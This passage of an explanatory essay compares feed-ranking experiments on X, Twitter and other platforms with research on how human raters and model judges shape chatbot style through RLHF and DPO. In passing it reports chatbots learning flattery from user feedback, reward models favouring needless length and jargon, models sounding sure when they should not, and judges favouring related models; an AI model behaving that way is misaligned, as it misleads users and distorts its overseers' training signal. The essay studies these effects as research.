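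Ranking also affects whom people choose to follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to stay on a randomly chosen feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could examine, the switch left people's chronological feeds with 60% more posts from conservative accounts. A chronological feed can therefore reflect earlier ranking, so comparing the two feeds may understate ranking's effect over the years.

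People in the experiment who switched to the ranked feed engaged more with X, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their opinions on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12. Those who switched the other way engaged slightly less, though the difference could be chance, and their opinions did not measurably change. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which Gauthier and colleagues recount, had a similar result. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one reduced engagement and changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

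These results limit the claim about emotion but don't refute it. A feed can show more anger without making its readers angrier in general, at least within a few weeks. The experiments also don't rule out an effect on authors, because changing the feed for a few thousand readers gives authors no reason to write differently.

In Gauthier and colleagues' data, the average post had 13,212 likes and 722 comments in the ranked feed, compared with 2,781 and 145 in the chronological feed. That is about one comment for every 18 likes in the ranked feed and one for every 19 in the chronological feed. If the ranker mainly promoted arguments, one might expect many more comments per like, but the clearest difference is popularity. The comparison is rough, because X's ranker predicts what an individual user will do and a high ranking itself brings likes. The ranked feed also had 58% fewer posts from news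 outlets and 21.5% more from entertainment accounts. These differences are consistent with a feed that includes many popular, harmless posts.

### Other ways to rank

In the audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preference made timelines happier and less angry, partisan and hostile. The drawback was that most of the improvement came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before.

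The researchers found a partial solution. Many tweets had the same rating and were ordered at random. Breaking those ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts could get different results.

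Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users set how much weight a feed gave each value they cared about. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, these feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. This approach avoids asking people to judge every post, but a feed built on one person's values may rarely challenge them. Epstein raised the same worry with 404 Media, calling the prospect of "value echo chambers" scary.

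A third approach ranks posts by how they might affect relations between groups. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election. A browser extension rearranged, replaced or added posts for six months. One system ranked posts higher if they had qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another also ranked posts with insults and outrage lower. The other three showed political posts that defied party stereotypes, political posts likely to interest both parties, or news from reliable outlets.

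Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, roughly as much as it has widened every two and a half years in recent decades. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise suggests that X's own ranking did not maximise the time users spent there.

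Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news and challenging stereotypes accounted for most of the decline, possibly because bad news and unwelcome surprises are unpleasant, or because the added posts displaced ones people valued. Stray and colleagues found no improvement in well-being or knowledge of the news. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the study could not show how people who write posts would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking.

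The system that ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower did best on balance, reducing polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant fall in users' reported experience. It rewarded compassion and personal stories, among other qualities. The flat-tyre post is a personal story about compassion that insults nobody, so a feed designed to reduce anger might well rank it higher.

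## What raters reward when they compare two answers

Unlike the users of a feed, raters work for a company that chooses and instructs them, so what they reward depends partly on how the company sets up the job.

### Who the raters are

OpenAI published an early account of this work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), its paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It chose about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI with a screening test, then had them rank the model's answers. Any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. OpenAI asked them to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests.

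Later projects are much bigger. Wang and colleagues report that NVIDIA's raters lived in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and those who judged scientific questions needed a relevant degree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a collection of preferences for which 3,603 people in five countries earned $28 to $90 an hour comparing answers. The typical rater made 67 comparisons.

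Many data workers have worse conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear standards for evaluating their work.

The companies behind the best-known chatbots publish little about their raters, so most of the recent information comes from journalists. Using leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that some of the company's trainers cheated by using AI. If raters have a chatbot do their work, some of the preferences recorded as human are another model's.

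凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows Katya, a former journalist who lost her content-marketing work to AI and found work with Mercor, a company that sells training data. On her first project, hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and Mercor cancelled the project within days. She next judged whether the answers in chatbot conversations followed instructions and had a suitable tone. The offer for that job arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the induction call, and she worked until she had to sleep.

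The lists on Katya's first project are part of a wider change. According to 凤凰网, companies found that chatbots trained on ratings learned to sound clever but remained unreliable, so they began paying professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says underemployed writers are among those now doing this work. The studies below mostly concern the older method of choosing between two answers, so their findings may apply less to models trained on experts' criteria.

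### How raters read

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters look at before they choose. They blurred the text on the screen so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. Each of 300 recruits judged ten pairs of answers from a set that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had published in 2022.

Raters seldom skipped the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more words towards the end, especially in the answer they later rejected. They most often reread the answer they eventually chose. The blurring slowed raters down, so they may have skipped more than they would on an ordinary screen. Skipping was not associated with more disagreement between raters, which suggests that the opening often gave them enough to decide.

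Lambert lists prefix bias, the outsized influence of an answer's opening, among the common faults of preference data. It would favour a strong first line, such as the hook in the flat-tyre post, much more than the question at the end, which some raters would never reach.

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute on average to choose between two answers, then nearly five more minutes to explain each choice aloud. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may vote based on length, tone or formatting instead.

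Raters also often disagree. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, they agreed 59% of the time, close to the 63% that Anthropic had reported. Agreement in the de Langis study was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. NVIDIA's data score 0.89 on a similar scale, but Wang and colleagues calculated this after removing the strongest disagreements, so the training data look more unanimous than the raters were.

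### Do raters like the words that chatbots overuse?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters' choices could explain the vocabulary of chatbots. To find words that a model uses more after post-training, they took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the first half of each. One was the base model. The other, Instruct, had been through post-training, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The researchers then compared how often the two versions used each word.

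| Word | Uses per million words, Base | Uses per million words, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 |

The increase for "nuanced" is more than 8,000%, but that percentage is unstable because Base used the word only once or twice in over two million words. The general pattern is more reliable, since Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and 813 of them significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts.

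This comparison cannot show that preferences caused the change, because Instruct also differs from Base in other ways, such as its training on example answers, tool use and avoiding unsafe output. Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment to see whether people prefer text that contains these words.

They had Instruct write up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords, and kept those of about 100 words. They also removed versions with notorious chatbot words such as "realm", which might have given the game away. Each remaining version received a score:

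**score = sum, over all its words, of (percentage increase from Base to Instruct ÷ 1,000)**

A word that Instruct uses twice as often as Base adds 0.1 to the score, while one use of "nuanced" adds about 8.3. For each abstract, the researchers paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, then kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, and they were almost the same length.

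The 400 recruits came from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, since technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each saw 20 of the pairs, plus several checks. Some checks contained an instruction in the middle of the text to click a particular button, and 158 people failed them. Others finished too few items or answered faster than anyone could read. Juzek and Ward excluded 47% of the recruits and kept 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. They say this exclusion rate is normal for online studies, but it leaves a sample of careful readers. A commercial project with looser checks would collect many choices from people like those they excluded.

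The remaining raters chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test, which treats every rating as independent, gives a probability below 1% that a gap this large would arise by chance. But the ratings came from only about 200 people, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. A second analysis allows for this and gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The researchers compared that figure with zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%, which would mean no preference. The figure is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a gap that chance would produce roughly one time in eight. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that raters prefer these words than its headline result suggests.

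When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and suggest that the word may have stood out to readers who already associated it with chatbots. If so, raters may once have liked the word and later stopped liking it. Still, raters now seem to avoid the word with the largest increase, which fits the theory poorly.

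High-scoring versions may also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as sentence structure. The researchers mention the "not X but Y" construction as a possible confound, though they saw no clear pattern when they read the pairs. Even a real preference of two or three points would be too small for a rater to notice, so it could explain heavy use of a word only if training amplified that preference.

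### Length, layout and tone

The evidence on layout is much stronger. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They used a neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred. They held length constant and left out questions with a single correct answer, such as mathematics problems.

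| Who chose | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to LMArena, a public site for comparing models | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Visitors to LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment raters | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment raters | Optimistic framing without criticism | +12 |
| Raters of Anthropic's 2022 data | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
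| Participants in PRISM, which invited talk about contested topics | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Participants in PRISM | Definite opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit users voting on comments | Definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit users voting on comments | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical advice | +10 |

These findings are correlations. An answer with bullet points may also be better organised, and the method cannot separate the effect of the bullet points from that of the organisation. But answers with a structured layout won across the collections, so a preference for structure is the best-supported of the supposed biases, though an estimated 18% of Community Alignment raters prefer paragraphs.

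Some of this preference may come from raters' instructions rather than their own taste. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, answers that are more readable because of their paragraphs, lists or tables "should generally be preferred". A major difference in readability and formatting can justify the strongest verdict, "much better", which also applies when one answer is correct and the other contains a major mistake.

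Longer answers also tend to win. In the sample used by de Langis and colleagues, preferred answers averaged 142 words and rejected ones 130. The extra words may contain useful information. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with similar content in three collections and found that richness of information strongly predicted preference in two. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that reward models often favour longer answers even when the added length adds nothing of substance. It describes the same bias towards needless jargon. If good answers in the training data often contain technical terms, a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves.

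Whether raters reward emojis depends on who the raters are. Movva and colleagues measured emojis as part of an informal, expressive tone that also includes jokes and exclamations. LMArena visitors strongly favoured this tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison.

A confident tone helps in some settings. Reddit voters favoured answers without hedging, and the raters of Anthropic's data marked down answers that expressed uncertainty or asked clarifying questions. A model trained on such data may learn to sound sure when it should not. But people discussing abortion or religion in PRISM preferred balance to firm opinions, and in one of the datasets Chevi and colleagues studied, a more authoritative style lowered an answer's odds of winning by 11%. People seem to want direct answers to practical questions but don't want to be told what to think about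 moral ones.

The evidence that raters reward agreement is less direct. Lambert treats sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement with the user) as a human weakness that rating instructions rarely address. Most raters judge conversations that someone else began, so they have less reason than the user to enjoy flattery. Community Alignment raters, who wrote their own prompts, liked optimism and disliked answers that dwelt on harms, but an upbeat answer can still disagree with the user. User feedback is a more likely source of flattery, as an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed in a later section, shows.

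### Trained writers and general readers

Judging the quality of prose takes closer reading than judging layout or length. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgments of 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with those of 516 college-educated general readers. The judges read pairs of excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, both up to 450 words long and in the style of the same well-known author. They did not know which was which, and trained writers never judged their own work.

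The researchers first gave the models only instructions and examples. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning they trained it further, on an author's complete works.

| How often judges chose the AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, fidelity to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
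| Fine-tuned model, fidelity to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted models are conversions from the odds ratios that the researchers report. For writing quality, these were 0.13 among trained writers and 1.82 among general readers. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, this squares the ordinary odds, so a ratio of 0.13 means that trained writers preferred human prose by a little under three to one. That is still a strong preference, but smaller than the almost eight to one that the researchers describe.

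General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement score was 0.08, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Yet overall they still favoured AI text. A reward model learns from thousands of such choices, so it can learn this preference even though a single choice is weak evidence of it.

Fine-tuning the models changed the trained writers' preferences, so these writers had no fixed objection to machine-written prose. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt the more confidently the software flagged it, but general readers showed no such aversion. Cliché density explained about 16% of this link among trained writers. The models date from 2024 and the task was literary imitation, so the percentages may not hold for newer models or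 for business prose.

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and personal essays written by three models. The writers made 8,035 changes, nearly eight per paragraph. The researchers sorted the problems into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary explanation, and found no model clearly better than the others.

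One of the paragraphs describes a father and daughter at a restaurant where "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The editor cut the chopsticks and the chef's twinkling eyes and added a reason for the dinners. The daughter now explains that the two of them have had dinner there for two years, since her mother died.

### One answer at a time

A rater choosing between two versions of the restaurant scene could not have made that edit. If both had humming conversation and twinkling eyes, either choice would have rewarded a cliché, which is why Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu object to pairwise rating. Movva and colleagues note that a dataset of comparisons can measure a preference only for features that differ between the paired answers.

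They also can't see how often the habit appears elsewhere. A contrast such as "Punctuality isn't about the clock, it's about what you stop for" may seem neat the first time. A person who uses a chatbot every day might meet the same construction hundreds of times and come to hate it. The difference between the two positions can be written as:

**value to a regular reader = sum of each answer's merits − cost of repetition across answers**

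Raters ordinarily judge one pair of answers at a time, so their choices don't measure the harm of repeating a device across many answers. Suppose that a neat contrast raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. The gain is two percentage points whether the model uses such contrasts in one answer out of a hundred or in ninety. Judging by the raters' choices alone, the model should use them whenever it can.

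Under NVIDIA's guidelines, raters mark repetition only within an answer or between it and earlier turns of the same conversation. A rater who makes 67 comparisons may notice a habit, but the form has no place to record that an answer resembles one from another conversation. X's feed partly addresses a related problem. Its August 2026 code lowers the score of a second post by the same author, which is possible because the software ranks many posts together. This adjustment would not lower the scores of posts by a hundred different authors who all used the same construction.

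Raters remember other text they have read, which limits this argument. If the recruits in Juzek and Ward's experiment marked down "nuanced" because they had seen it too often in chatbots' writing, repetition had begun to count against the word even in a single comparison. The trained writers' dislike of detectable AI prose could have the same cause. But raters correct for a habit in this way only after it has become notorious, and only if they recognise it. The general readers in the literary study either didn't recognise the style or didn't mind it.

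### Where the comparison with feeds breaks down

Anger is the clearest difference between what succeeds in feeds and what raters choose. Twitter's ranking favoured angry political posts, but a rater who finds an answer infuriating will choose the other one. Companies' instructions also discourage anger by asking raters for helpful and harmless answers. In PRISM, where people discussed highly contentious subjects, a neutral tone helped an answer win.

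Who the raters are and what instructions they get seem to matter as much as the act of choosing quickly. LMArena visitors also compare two answers, but they are volunteers who write their own prompts and follow no guidelines. They voted heavily against refusals and often for toxic content, and they liked jokes. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit voters often shared LMArena voters' preferences, while Anthropic's raters and the participants in PRISM and Community Alignment tended to have the opposite ones. These differences are too large to come from a single quick taste shared by everyone who reacts to text.

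Personal anecdotes also transfer poorly, since a story about hiring an analyst may charm readers on LinkedIn but would seem odd from a chatbot. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured how human an answer sounds by using a language model to estimate whether the words were more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". Across five preference datasets, people tended to choose the less human-sounding answer, though the differences were small. In a further study, readers complained that pleasantries such as "happy to help" added words without information, and that claims to human experience could be misleading.

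Feeds and raters most plausibly share a preference for text that is easy to scan and quickly makes a definite point. Reddit voters and paid raters both reward directness, and visible structure helps with both. But LinkedIn's broetry puts each sentence in its own paragraph, while the raters' favourite layout has headings and bullet points. A hook could benefit from the attention raters give to openings, but none of these studies tests one or isolates the effect of "not X but Y" or the list of three, the two features of the flat-tyre post that readers most associate with chatbots.

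Raters have less reason to reward a closing question. It can bring replies in a feed, but a rater has no reply button, and the raters in Anthropic's data preferred direct advice to a question. If the prompt asked for a LinkedIn post, however, raters would be judging whether the text suits LinkedIn, and they might reward a hook and a closing question because successful posts there are supposed to have them.

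## How training turns a slight preference into a habit

Raters seem to have at most a small preference for the words that chatbots overuse, yet many readers notice those words at once. Training can amplify that small preference into a habit, and the amount of amplification depends on a setting the developer chooses.

### From choices to scores

Most methods begin with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the difference between two scores determines how often raters choose one answer over the other:

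**probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))**

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so we can also calculate it from the percentage. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, people chose the version with more chatbot vocabulary 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476), or about 0.096.

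A developer also needs scores for answers that nobody has rated, which is the job of the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual design: a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to lower its loss on each pair:

**loss = −ln(probability that the reward model's scores give to the rater's actual choice)**

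If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is larger.

Suppose 1,000 raters compare the same two texts, A and B, and 524 choose A. A reward model's average loss is lowest when it scores A 0.096 higher than B, so the slight preference remains in the scores even though nearly half the raters disagreed. But scoring the texts this way instead of equally lowers the average loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6920. With few examples, the model could easily miss such a slight preference, or learn one that does not exist.

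### The reward and the KL penalty

In RLHF, the developer then tunes the language model towards higher rewards while charging it for moving away from where it started:

**maximise: average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model**

The KL divergence is an average over the answers the tuned model writes. Each answer contributes the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the starting model, so an answer that has become twice as likely contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. Beta (β) sets how strongly training penalizes this drift from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the language model could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

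This trade-off has an exact solution:

**tuned probability = starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z**

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Computing it is expensive, but it cancels out when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

**tuned odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B) ÷ β)**

DPO is designed to reach the same solution. It rewrites the reward as β × ln(tuned probability ÷ starting probability) and puts that expression into the loss above, so each pair of answers adjusts the language model directly.

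DPO and RLHF are not always equivalent, however. Suppose the starting model writes B ten times as often as A, and the reward gap multiplies the odds of A by 2.6. The best tuned model under the RLHF objective still writes B almost four times as often as A, although raters prefer A. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the equivalence fails in such cases. DPO then optimises for improvement over the starting model, and its loss can keep falling while the model still favours the answer that raters rejected. A slight preference therefore has much less effect on a construction that the starting model almost never uses.

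### What happens to a 52.4% preference

At a beta of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.096 multiplies the odds of the preferred text by e^(0.096/0.1), or about 2.6. At a beta of 0.05, the factor is about 6.8. Training multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/beta. At a beta of 1, that factor would equal the raters' odds, so all the amplification comes from choosing a smaller beta.

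The table shows how often the tuned model would write A if the starting model wrote A and B equally often.

| Raters choose A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 52.4% | 52.4% | 72% | 87% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the rewards stay on the Bradley-Terry scale. Doubling every reward also doubles every gap, so a beta of 0.1 means little without the scale of the rewards. The figures also assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Training may stop short of it or, with DPO, overshoot it. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and others showing that the rewards implied by DPO can grow towards infinity.

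The third assumption matters most for vocabulary. The gap of 0.096 is between whole abstracts that differ in many words, so the full factor of 2.6 can't be attributed to any single word. After post-training, Llama used the verb "underscore" 29 times as often as its base version did. For preference tuning alone to cause that increase, raters would have to choose texts with the word over equally good texts without it about 58% of the time at a beta of 0.1, or 54% at a beta of 0.05. Both figures are higher than the 52.4% that Juzek and Ward found for versions packed with such words. Either developers tune much harder than this example supposes, or something other than preference tuning caused much of the increase.

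The formula also magnifies measurement error. Given the standard error, the true preference in that experiment could plausibly be anywhere from 49.3% to 55.5%. At a beta of 0.1, that range corresponds to factors from about 0.8, which would make the words rarer, to about 9.

### Planted and real preferences

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested amplification by adding a preference of known strength to the training data. They took existing pairs of answers and signed each answer with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters with built-in biases towards some names then voted on the pairs. When two answers differed only in the name, the answer with a name common among Black Americans won about 67% of the votes. The starting model gave such names a probability of 52%, and DPO raised it to 99%.

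The same researchers then used MultiPref, a collection of judgments by 227 real raters. Answers with at least 1.5 times as many words as their rivals won about 73% of the time, as did answers with headings, bullet points or similar markup when their rivals had none. DPO lengthened answers but had little effect on markup, so the strength of a preference alone does not determine the outcome. A small model's answers became a third longer, while the share with markup rose only from 58% to 62%, which could be chance. A larger model's answers grew by 22%, and its use of markup hardly changed.

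Ferrara and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it shows that a strong preference in the data does not always become a strong habit. Formatted answers may often have won because they were also longer, in which case the model could satisfy the raters by writing more, without adding markup.

### A reward for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a bias towards familiar text, which is more general than a preference for names or length. They call it typicality bias, and draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. This bias is close to the quick human taste that may shape both feeds and ratings.

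To put familiarity into the mathematics, Zhang and colleagues measure it by the probability that a base model gives to a text. Conventional phrasing gets a high probability. They then write the reward as:

**reward = true quality + α × ln(base model's probability of the text)**

Alpha (α) is the strength of the bias. Take the base model as the starting model and put this reward into the solution for RLHF. The logarithm and the exponential cancel, which leaves the base model's probability raised to a power:

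**tuned probability is proportional to (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality ÷ β)**

If alpha is above zero, the exponent is above one, and likely texts become more likely at the expense of unlikely ones. If alpha is 0.5 and beta is 0.1, for example, the exponent is 6. If the base model splits 60/40 between two equally good phrasings, the tuned model then splits about 92/8, because 0.6 to the sixth power is more than eleven times 0.4 to the sixth power. If the base model chose one of the two phrasings only one time in twenty, the tuned model would choose it about once in 47 million times.

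Typicality bias could make posts like the flat-tyre post more formulaic even if no rater likes hooks. If most of the LinkedIn posts that a base model has read open with a hook, a general reward for familiarity would make that opening nearly universal. Typicality bias does much less to explain "underscore", which the base model rarely used, because sharpening the base model's probabilities should have made a rare word rarer.

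To measure the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Alpha was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Moving an answer from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical raised its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

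A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* compared five base models with the recorded choices in four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability between 51.6% and 61.7% of the time.

One of two equally correct answers may still be clearer, more complete or better written, though, and clear writing may also be more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to produce pairs of stories that differed only in predictability, but the less predictable stories were often incoherent. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. The two researchers judged the more predictable story better in six of eight pairs, without knowing which story was which. Raters who choose familiar text may sometimes choose it only because it makes sense.

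The researchers also estimated alpha from a text's average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one), while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for two texts of equal length is 1 + alpha/(beta × number of tokens). For texts of 100 tokens, an alpha of 0.57 and a beta of 0.1, the exponent falls to 1.06, and a 60/40 split becomes about 61/39. An exponent of 6 therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate its strength. The evidence that raters favour typical text is much better than the evidence for how far this narrows a long answer.

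### Other causes of narrowing

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the raters' choices, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising the average reward. If one joke scores 1.00 and another 0.99, the model earns the highest average by telling the first one every time. The KL penalty weakens this tendency but doesn't remove it. The paper proposes dividing the reward for an outcome by how often the model already produces it, so that a slightly worse joke would appear almost as often as the best one.

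Much of the narrowing may happen before preference tuning begins. Nik Khah and Bahreini had successive versions of two open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write 1,389 very short stories. They used an unrelated base model to measure how surprising each token was. Training on example answers made Zephyr's stories about 25% less surprising and OLMo-2's about 9%. After preference tuning with DPO, the reductions were 24% and 7%, so by this measure it added no further narrowing.

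A different measure did show an effect of DPO. The final version of each model scored its own family's stories as more familiar when they were written after DPO than when they were written after training on examples alone. Part of this effect was specific to the family, since the other family's final model did not share it. This fits the idea of a house style, in which a model develops its own habits without its prose becoming easier for every reader to predict. The comparison is less certain for Zephyr, because its version after DPO is also its final version and was scoring its own stories.

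The narrowing can be worse in larger models. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked models of many sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and had another model label features such as setting, genre and the main character's name. The stories' variety increased with model size among base models but decreased among post-trained ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model fits the example answers more closely and so also copies their lack of variety. When they reduced the number of topics or characters' personas in the examples in a controlled experiment, the output also became less varied.

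By the same logic, varied examples should produce varied output. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found that they can. They trained four models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, two independent answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, for three of the four models. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. For computer programs, two models began with more variety than human programmers and two with less, and training moved all four towards the human level. Training on few examples can have the opposite effect. The model that began closest to human variety became much more repetitive before it recovered.

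These experiments show that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow output, but they used examples of human behaviour rather than preferences, and survey answers and programs have little prose style. Skobelev and colleagues also cite mixed results for preference tuning. Kirk and others found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. Karouzos and others found that some families of models lose most of their variety during training on examples, and others during DPO.

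### When a model replaces the rater

Human judgments cost money and take time, so developers often have a language model choose between the answers. This doesn't remove the preference for typical text. In one dataset that Zhang and colleagues examined, GPT-4 made the choices. Base models agreed with it 57.5% to 60.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the human ratings in NVIDIA's data.

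Nik Khah and Bahreini describe several studies that found similar preferences in language models used as judges. Wataoka and others found that model judges score predictable text higher than human raters do. Tutone and others found that a model judge preferred the typical AI style to the less predictable style of human-written stories. Li and others found that judges favour answers from models related to them. A developer who trains a model on such judgments could reinforce the style of earlier models.

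Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training makes this worse by changing a model's taste as a judge in the same way as its taste as a writer. They asked each version of OLMo-2 and Zephyr which story was better in 200 pairs written by the other model family, showing each pair in both orders and allowing for differences in length. Training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. The best estimates of the increase were all below one percentage point, although with only ten story prompts the researchers could not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

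A judge can also prefer predictable text before any post-training. On an average pair, the base version of OLMo-2 leaned about 2.6 points towards the more predictable story, while Zephyr's base model showed no such lean. A steady lean of that size is about as large as the 52.4% preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment, and a developer who trained on such a judge's choices could amplify it in the same way.

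Human raters differ from one another, so their biases can partly cancel out. This happened among Ferrara's simulated raters, where one group of twenty leaned against the names that the others favoured. When a developer relies on a single model judge, there is no opposing group, so any bias the judge has affects every comparison.

Training did change the judges in other ways. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was "more creative", longer stories won more often after training, and the verdicts depended more on which story came first. When they asked which was "better", training pushed Zephyr's judges further towards longer stories but OLMo-2's further towards shorter ones.

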